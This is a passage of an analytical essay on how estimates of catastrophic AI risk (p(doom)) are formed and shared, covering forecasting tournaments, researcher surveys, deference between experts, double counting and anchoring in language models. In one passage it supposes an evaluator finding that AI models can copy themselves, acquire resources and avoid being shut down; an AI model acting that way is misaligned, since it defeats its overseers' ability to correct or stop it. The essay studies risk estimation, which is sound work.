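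The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptical group's before the project and still 167 times afterwards.

The skeptics didn't move in any clear direction, as their median rose but their mean fell. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Another raised theirs only to correct a typo. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. If each change had been equally likely to be up or down, the chance of all six going in the same direction would have been about 3%.

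The participants' own explanations suggest that this was not due to the skeptics' influence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they had become more optimistic because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had come to see an AI takeover without a catastrophe as more likely. The sixth gave no reason. Nobody cited the skeptics' low numbers, although people don't always notice what has influenced them.

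Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well either, because each side could summarize the other's best arguments. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected it in 2450. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. Because the skeptics gave a figure as high as 30%, it is less likely that they said 0.12% merely to keep up a reputation for doubting AI risk.

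### Whose change of mind would matter

The project also produced the most direct evidence that these experts pay attention to their peers. Participants considered dozens of events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how each would change their p(doom). Rosenberg and colleagues then ranked the events by how much participants expected to learn from them, which depends on how likely each event is and how much it would change their p(doom). For both groups, the top-ranked event was people like themselves changing their minds.

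The skeptics' top event was the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament coming to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If that happened, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned participants' top event was at least three of five named alignment researchers saying their p(doom) had halved. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if this happened and raise it to about 32% if it didn't. The same change among alignment researchers would not alter the median skeptic's estimate.

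These answers make herding within each group plausible but don't show that it has occurred. Participants were predicting their own reactions and may have been wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues also think that if superforecasters became ten times more worried, participants would mainly take this as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. In that case, a skeptic who moved to 1% would be responding partly to the superforecasters and partly to that information.

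### The 2025 check on accuracy

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Experts did worse on some other questions, such as the future cost of green hydrogen.

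The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. If everyone had converged on the same answers, the median would have been no better than any one person's forecast, so participants' forecasts still differed a good deal after four months of discussion. But most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and taking the median couldn't remove that shared error.

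Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so it gave participants no reason to move towards either group. In the network experiments, crowds improved because more accurate people revised less, but a tournament participant who wanted to follow the most accurate forecasters would have found them at every level of concern. This evidence is limited because most of the 38 questions had little to do with whether AI might kill everyone, and the four on AI progress are too few to show who understands AI best.

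### Researcher surveys since 2016

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses. News reports often mention "the 5% figure" from these surveys, but the researchers answered several different questions.

| Question | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI can do every task better than people, will its long-run effect be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)"? | 5% | 5% | 5% |
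| Will AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Will humans' inability to control advanced AI cause such an outcome? | Not asked | 10% | 10% |

The wording of the question changed the median answer more than seven years of AI progress did. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median in 2023 was 10%, twice as high as the median for the general question. AI Impacts gave the questions to different people, so no individual had to be inconsistent. The doubling from 5% in 2016 to 10% in 2023 therefore came entirely from comparing answers to different questions.

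Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the 5% medians don't show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the second question in 2023, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all found a median of exactly 5%, but this doesn't necessarily show that researchers are anchored on a famous number. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 could have seen the 2016 result, which journalists and AI safety researchers quoted widely, but the 2016 respondents had no earlier survey result to copy. A separate survey of AI researchers in 2019 found a median of 2% on a similar question, so the median hasn't been 5% in every survey.

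Rounding could produce the same stability. Suppose respondents choose whichever of 0, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% is closest to their actual estimate. Rounding doesn't change the order of the answers, so the median of the rounded answers is the true median, rounded. It will be 5% whenever the true median is between 3% and 7.5%, so researchers' true median could more than double without changing the published figure.

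The third possibility is that typical researchers in all three years honestly thought the risk was about 5%. They weren't just repeating old answers, because between the 2022 and 2023 surveys their combined estimate of when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Someone can expect such AI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous, particularly when the question about risk asks them to assume that it exists.

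### Who answers, and what the question assumes

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many of the questions reflected the views of people who worry about existential risk. If he is right, the framing could affect the results by changing people's answers and by discouraging some people from answering at all.

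In a survey after the FRI tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without this assumption to 1% with it, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. These increases are reasonable, since AI poses more risk if it has been built than if it may never be, but it would be a mistake to quote the higher figures without the condition.

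Refusals to take part could matter as much. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Suppose that for every 100 people who answered, 25 others refused because they found the idea of extinction far-fetched, and would have said zero. Including them would lower the median to roughly the 38th percentile of the answers given. The published estimate would then be too high, even if everyone who answered did so independently.

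The organizers, who answered questions about their methods in 2025, tried to prevent self-selection by revealing little about the survey's contents in the invitation and by paying people to take part, which should attract some who have no strong feelings about extinction. These are good precautions, but they don't address how the wording affects people who do answer. They may also have become less effective, because a researcher who had read about the 2022 survey could guess what was in the next one.

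### The Harvard event

If established estimates are hard to move, a single event should have more effect on people new to the subject. In the 2026 Harvard study, attendees' median rose from 50% to 70%, and they also reported how much they had known beforehand. At the event, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

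Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
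| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had known nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. The newcomers also gained the most confidence.

Sensible learning would produce this pattern, because newcomers hear the main arguments for the first time, while experts have already taken them into account. But newcomers should also be easier to anchor, and they had just spent an hour with a speaker whose book title implies a close to 100% chance of death if anyone builds superintelligence. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after such a talk, although the poll was anonymous.

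The result for experts is weak evidence because there were only ten of them. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who knew a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Attendees also rated their own expertise, and only after the event.

The biggest problem is still the lack of a control group, since some people might have changed their answers even without the talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed, the average change among everyone who attended would be smaller than 6 points. Kestin and Soares could have reduced the first problem by randomly giving half the audience only the survey after the event, so that nobody in that half had an earlier answer to remember or reconsider.

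To isolate the effect of a stated p(doom), the organizers would have had to hold two otherwise identical events and have the speaker give the figure at only one.

### When news and opinions arrive together

The same difficulty arises when estimates change across a whole profession. Suppose a group of researchers has an average p(doom) 10 points higher in late 2026 than in mid-2025. In between, they saw AI systems win mathematical honors years earlier than most forecasters expected, and they also saw Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate. Either the progress or the opinions could explain the rise.

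The economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. When members of a group change together, it is hard to tell whether they are affecting one another or responding to the same thing. A simple model shows why. Suppose each person's estimate changes by

n + b × the group's average change

Here, n is the direct effect of the news and b is the strength of social influence. Averaging over the group gives

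average change = n/(1 − b)

A 10-point rise in the average could come from news worth 10 points with no social influence (b = 0), news worth 5 points with b at 0.5, or news worth 2 points with b at 0.8. The average is the same in all three cases, so measuring it more precisely cannot distinguish them.

The two causes also affect each other. Striking progress leads more people to publish their estimates, and a warning from someone inside an AI company can be evidence about unreleased models. A researcher who raised their p(doom) after reading Coxon's post may have been influenced by the company's private knowledge, by Coxon's opinion or by the post's 110 million views.

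FRI already runs a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, and could use it to test whether a published figure changes their estimates. If a new survey's median were due for publication on a known date, FRI could ask a randomly chosen half of the panel for a p(doom) the day before and the other half the day after. Both halves would have seen almost the same AI progress, so any clear difference between them would probably come from the published figure. The test would measure only the immediate effect of one figure, and would miss the influence of all the estimates the panel already knew.

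Researchers could also check who raised their estimates and who lowered them. Alarming news should lead most people to raise their estimates, wherever they started, whereas a published figure of 10% should lead people who started above it to lower theirs. As with the AI Impacts poll, they would have to allow for regression to the mean by comparing people who saw the figure with similar people who didn't.

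Other forecasts by the same people would also help distinguish the influence of published estimates from a response to new evidence. A breakthrough in AI should change their predictions of what AI will be able to do next year, but someone else's p(doom) should have little effect on those predictions. If a panel's p(doom) doubled while its forecasts of AI abilities, accidents and regulation stayed the same, influence would become a more likely explanation.

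The 2023 follow-up suggests another method, asking people in advance how they would react to specific news. The median skeptic said that their p(doom) would rise from 0.1% to 1% if a respected evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If an evaluator reported this and a skeptic who had made that prediction then said 5%, the finding would account for the rise to 1%, by the skeptic's own earlier judgment. The remaining fivefold increase must come from something else, such as other news, other people's estimates or the skeptic's failure to foresee how alarming the finding would feel.

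## Deference, double counting and how to collect usable estimates

Researchers could separate evidence from influence more easily if people said how much of their p(doom) came from others. Geoffrey Hinton did this in a question-and-answer session posted in June 2024 by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. He said he thought the risk was above 50%, but he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He put an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" at 10% to 20%.

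### Two answers to one question

Hinton's estimate of more than 50% is his independent impression, which he reaches from his own evidence and reasoning. His estimate of 10% to 20% is all-things-considered, meaning it also gives weight to what other people believe. An independent impression can still draw on other people's arguments, so someone who finds Hinton's reasons convincing can include them in their own, but not the fact that a Nobel laureate believes the conclusion.

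*Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. Gregory Lewis later called this opinion "credence by my lights" and the opinion after factoring in other people's views "credence all things considered".

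Anyone who wants to pool a group's evidence needs independent impressions, so that each person's evidence enters the average only once. But people making their own decisions should usually rely on their all-things-considered estimate. Someone who puts p(doom) at 50% and learns that equally careful people say 5% has learned that they may have made a mistake. It would be reckless to ignore that when choosing a career or voting on a law.

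People can defer without forgetting their first view. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who accepts that the experts are probably right but still can't see what was wrong with their own reasoning. It calls this state an inclination and argues that inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

Acting on independent impressions may also sometimes be better than deferring. Suppose 100 researchers can each work on one of two ways that AI might cause a catastrophe, and 60 of them think the first is more likely. If they all defer to the majority, nobody works on the second, but if they follow their own impressions, 40 people do, which is probably a better division of labor.

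Hinton gave other people's opinions a lot of weight. If his own view is 50% and the people he knows average 5%, an estimate of 15% gives his view 22% of the weight. If they average 10%, his view gets 12.5%. Either way, a reader who adopts 15% because Hinton understands neural networks is mostly deferring to people Hinton didn't name.

### How Hinton's two figures spread

Hinton's statement contains two figures, but people usually quote only one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives his figure of above 50% and labels it a personal estimate. Axios gave only the 10% to 20% figure in its report on the September 2026 controversy. Both sources report him accurately, but someone compiling a list from them could easily record two estimates from one person.

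Axios also listed Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% beside Hinton's, as two influential people who had long shared Hubinger's concern. The two estimates may not be independent. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that Musk told a conference in March 2024 "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton" that the risk is about 10% or 20%. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reported that a year later Hinton told CBS he was in the unfortunate position of "happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10% to 20%.

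Each man has therefore cited the other. Musk could still have reached the figure alone, and Hinton's "happening to agree" suggests a coincidence. But if Musk relied partly on Hinton, and Hinton took Musk's opinion into account, some of Hinton's own opinion came back to him as apparent support. Hinton called the figure a "wild guess" in the same CBS interview. He also told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reported.

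### How deference distorts an average

Suppose three people's independent impressions are 50%, 10% and 5%, which average 21.7%. The people at 10% and 5% publish first. The third person sees their average, 7.5%, and reports 28.75%, halfway between that and 50%. The three published figures average 14.6%.

The mean falls because, as on Estimize, the early speakers' evidence counts twice. Their weights rise from one third to about 0.42 each, while the third person's falls to 0.17:

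(5/12 × 10) + (5/12 × 5) + (1/6 × 50) = 14.6

The average depends heavily on who publishes first. If the person at 50% had published first and the other two had each moved halfway towards that figure, the average would have been 35.8%.

| Who publishes first | Published figures (%) | Mean (%) | Weight of the 50% impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all answer privately) | 50, 10, 5 | 21.7 | 0.33 |
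| The people at 10% and 5% | 28.75, 10, 5 | 14.6 | 0.17 |
| The person at 50% | 50, 30, 27.5 | 35.8 | 0.67 |

More sensible deference can make the published average worse. If the three people have equally good evidence, the late speaker's best estimate is the mean of all three impressions, 21.7%, so moving only halfway gave the others' estimates too little weight. But if the late speaker reports 21.7% instead of 28.75%, the published mean falls further, to 12.2%.

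A reader who knows how the late speaker reached 28.75% can double that figure and subtract 7.5 to recover the original impression of 50%. Few published estimates include enough information to do this, and Hinton is unusual in having revealed even his starting point.

### Tracing an estimate to its source

Some estimates have a partly documented history. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report broke the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to over 10%. In an online discussion of the report, Carlsmith said the public estimates he recalled most easily were Toby Ord's 10% by 2100 and two surveys with medians of 5%. His own estimate then appeared with Ord's in the background material for FRI's 2022 tournament. A participant who read both might have counted them as two independent estimates, although Carlsmith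 already knew Ord's figure. Carlsmith's number may not have come from Ord's, since he gave separate reasons for each step and a plausible range from 0.1% to 40%.

An employee of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours described a more direct case of deference. The employee listened to people with high estimates, found their arguments fairly persuasive, and then lowered the resulting estimate to allow for social pressure in that community, ending up near 5%. The employee noted that such discounting could encourage exaggeration. If listeners halve every figure, a speaker who believes 40% has to say 80% to be understood, and anyone who takes the 80% literally is misled. Another participant in the discussion doubted that people exaggerate for this reason, but suspected that many say 5% when they mean they can't rule the danger out.

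Published figures can also become inputs to research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates its scenarios with estimates copied from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. The paper uses the figures responsibly, because it says that p(doom) is too uncertain to support a prediction. Even so, a reader who sees one of them there may mistake it for a result of economic research.

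### Whom people defer to

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, Sam Clarke voiced a suspicion that people were treating one another's forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive as independent, when all of them came from the same ten or so people. Clarke wrote that discussions of p(doom) may have the same problem.

One reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader questioned a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring to him was sensible, but a listener who counted these as a dozen separate informed opinions would have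 been far too confident.

Clarke also surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about whom they deferred to on timelines, and 91 responded. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

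These names may represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to. The organizers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar enough assumptions to count as one cluster. They also suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to people in the main clusters. The large number of people who said they relied on themselves may also be too high, because having one's own view is prestigious in this community. One reader admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's figures had "very largely affected" a timeline that felt like their own.

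The survey supports Clarke's suspicion about this small group, though not about AI researchers in general. Respondents volunteered, and nobody asked them how much weight they gave each person. They were also forecasting when AI would arrive, not whether it would kill everyone.

Some members of the community think its concern about AI is partly social. They report pressure to accept a respected person's argument in full when they would rather give it only some weight, and note that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried. Others reply that social pressure outside the community is stronger and pushes the other way, because extinction from AI sounds like science fiction and people don't want to look foolish.

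Newcomers to the Bay Area might also become more worried because they hear better arguments there. And a worried community can form without anyone influencing anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people's estimates scatter around 10% by chance, and only those whose estimates are 20% or more take jobs in AI safety. The median estimate in that group would be above 20%.

People can also move away from an estimate because of who gave it. Another reader of Clarke's post called this anti-deference. If Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, people who distrust Marcus may become more confident that it is coming soon. Herding research could miss this effect because these readers move away from the published estimate. But readers who react this way still come to share an error.

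### Language models as respondents

Polling AI models may seem to avoid human social pressure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researcher survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The headline figure of 10% lies between the median (5%) and mean (16.2%) of researchers' answers in 2023.

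The agreement is weak evidence that the researchers were right. Language models learn from text that now includes the surveys, Hinton's interviews and many lists of p(doom) figures. A person may remember what they thought before first hearing a p(doom), but a model has no earlier opinion to report. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same text, so 241 models could provide little more independent evidence than a few.

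Telling a model to ignore other people's estimates doesn't ensure that its own is independent, because it can follow the instruction and still choose inputs that lead to a familiar answer. The software company Opper asked 49 models to build their own mathematical simulations of the risk from advanced AI and told them not to use anyone else's p(doom). The median answer was 21%. The instruction may be part of why the median was higher than 10%, but the question also covered a wider range of catastrophes, which alone could explain the difference.

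Models can also be influenced while they are answering. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate of the chance of extinction from 25% to 10% after reading other models' answers. It cited their argument that some people would survive even a terrible catastrophe and their claim that expert surveys put the median existential risk at 5% to 10%. Existential risk usually includes more than extinction, so the survey figures weren't quite estimates of the chance of extinction. This one exchange doesn't show whether the argument or the survey figures lowered the estimate more.

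Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested such influence. They gave three GPT models 62 forecasting questions, each with a low or a high hint. For example, a model asked to predict the temperature in Ottawa might see that "Tom" had predicted 60°F or that "Sally" had predicted 76°F. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the models gave higher answers with the high hint than with the low one. Telling the models to ignore the hint or to reason step by step wasn't enough to prevent this. Some hints contained useful information, so following them wasn't always a mistake.

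Lou and Sun also asked each question 30 times. The answers hardly varied in 78 of 108 tests that gave the two stronger models only a relevant fact. Thirty identical answers from one model count as only one estimate, even if their average looks precise.

A better test would be to train two small models on the same text, with every p(doom) figure removed from one copy. If both models gave similar estimates, the figures would matter less than the arguments around them. But small models may be too weak to produce sensible estimates of extinction risk, and removing the numbers would still leave verbal estimates such as "almost certain doom".

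### Publishing an estimate now or later

Nobody can check an unpublished estimate for errors or compare it with others, and silence can hide how worried people are. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, complained that organizations concerned about AI tended to publish low figures. In 2017, for example, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1% to 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would then have given more than 10% for a similar outcome. He argued that these cautious statements together gave readers a distorted picture, even if each seemed reasonable.

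After others disputed Bensinger's account of what the researchers thought, Bensinger surveyed people in the field to try to settle the argument. Their estimates were around 30%, far above the figures that organizations had published. However, in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger suggests that the online argument might have changed the answers of people who had followed it.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* makes a different argument against publishing a single p(doom), although it lists many such figures. Some people give a high figure because they think humanity can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think humanity could but won't. If readers assume everyone means the first, they may give up, which could help bring about the catastrophe.

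Conditional estimates would prevent this confusion. Suppose one person puts the risk at 80% if companies keep racing and 10% if governments stop them, and gives governments a 20% chance of doing so. Their p(doom) is 66%:

(0.8 × 80) + (0.2 × 10) = 66

Two people might both put p(doom) at 66%, but if one thinks the risk depends on what governments do and the other thinks it is 66% regardless, only the first has a strong reason to campaign for a halt.

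Survey organizers can publish estimates without causing herding among participants by keeping the results private until the last participant has answered, much as Estimize made first forecasts blind. A delay of a few weeks does little harm when the estimates rest on public evidence. It could do a lot of harm if a researcher gives a high estimate because of something they have seen inside an AI company. In that case, the researcher should promptly report what they saw, even if the estimate is published later.

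### Collecting estimates that others can use

Private first answers are the simplest safeguard, and FRI's tournament already used them. They can't remove the influence of what people read beforehand, but an organizer can reduce it by asking questions that have no well-known answer, such as the chance that humanity loses control of AI within five years of a specific technical milestone. People might still adjust a published p(doom) to fit the question, but they couldn't simply repeat it. Background material should also leave out earlier estimates until everyone has answered.

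Participants should then give both kinds of estimate, starting with the independent impression. An analyst could pool the independent impressions without counting early speakers twice, and compare them with the second set to see how much people defer. In the three-person example, the analyst could average 50%, 10% and 5% instead of working backwards from 28.75%.

This method's main weakness is that people may not know their own independent impression. One reader of Clarke's post argued that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are just trusting the speaker. People also tend to hear arguments that others have selected, and may never encounter the best objections. The two kinds of estimate can merge over time, as Gowers found with his own and borrowed ideas. A stated independent impression therefore depends less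 on other people's views than an ordinary p(doom) does, but it is not necessarily statistically independent.

Asking respondents where their estimates came from can reveal some of the remaining dependence. Clarke's post suggests that people say plainly "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", or admit that they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. Suppose 20 people answer a survey. Twelve answer 10% and say they are deferring to Hubinger, while the other eight give their own estimates, which average 30%. The mean of all 20 answers is 18%, but counting Hubinger's opinion only once leaves nine estimates with a mean of 27.8%.

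This correction depends on how well people remember whose views shaped their estimates. One reader of Clarke's post had often asked people whom they were deferring to, and they either gave no answer or said only that they had heard many people say the same thing. Organizers should also ask about sources after collecting the estimates, because a question that mentions Hinton's 10% to 20% would remind everyone of it.

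Participants can next exchange reasons with the numbers and names removed. Yoshua Bengio's estimate of about 20%, for example, was based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or the people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale. A reader who thinks human-level AI is almost certain within the decade can accept the second judgment and still reach a much higher estimate than Bengio's. A reader who sees only the 20% can't tell which judgment they disagree with. But even without names and numbers, written reasons often show how worried their author is, and a good writer can have too much influence.

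Finally, the organizer can randomly assign half the participants to see a published estimate before answering, as in the experiment on the public proposed earlier. If those who see a published estimate of 10% give an average of 18%, and those who don't see it give an average of 24%, the organizer should report the 24% as the better guide to what participants thought beforehand.

A reader of Clarke's post proposed going further by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and comparing their revised answer with the ideal one. The reader suggested calculating the ideal answer by multiplying the odds from the two estimates. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so estimates of 20% and 10% have odds of 1/4 and 1/9. Multiplying these gives odds of 1/36, or a probability of about 2.7%, which is lower than either estimate.

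The rule makes sense if both people started at 50% and separately found evidence that lowered their estimates, because the evidence then adds up. The general rule for two people with independent evidence and the same starting point is

combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds)/starting odds

If both people had instead started at 1%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and the combined answer would be about 73%. If they had relied on exactly the same evidence, there would be no separate evidence to combine, and they would have to work out why they interpreted it differently. The same pair of estimates can therefore justify 2.7%, 73% or something in between, depending on what each person believed beforehand and how much of their evidence they share.

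Organizers should therefore publish the full set of answers, along with what each person had seen and whom they relied on, so that others can combine them under different assumptions. A single summary figure can hide much of the distribution even when respondents have not influenced each other. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If a few more people in every hundred had answered 10%, the published median would have doubled.
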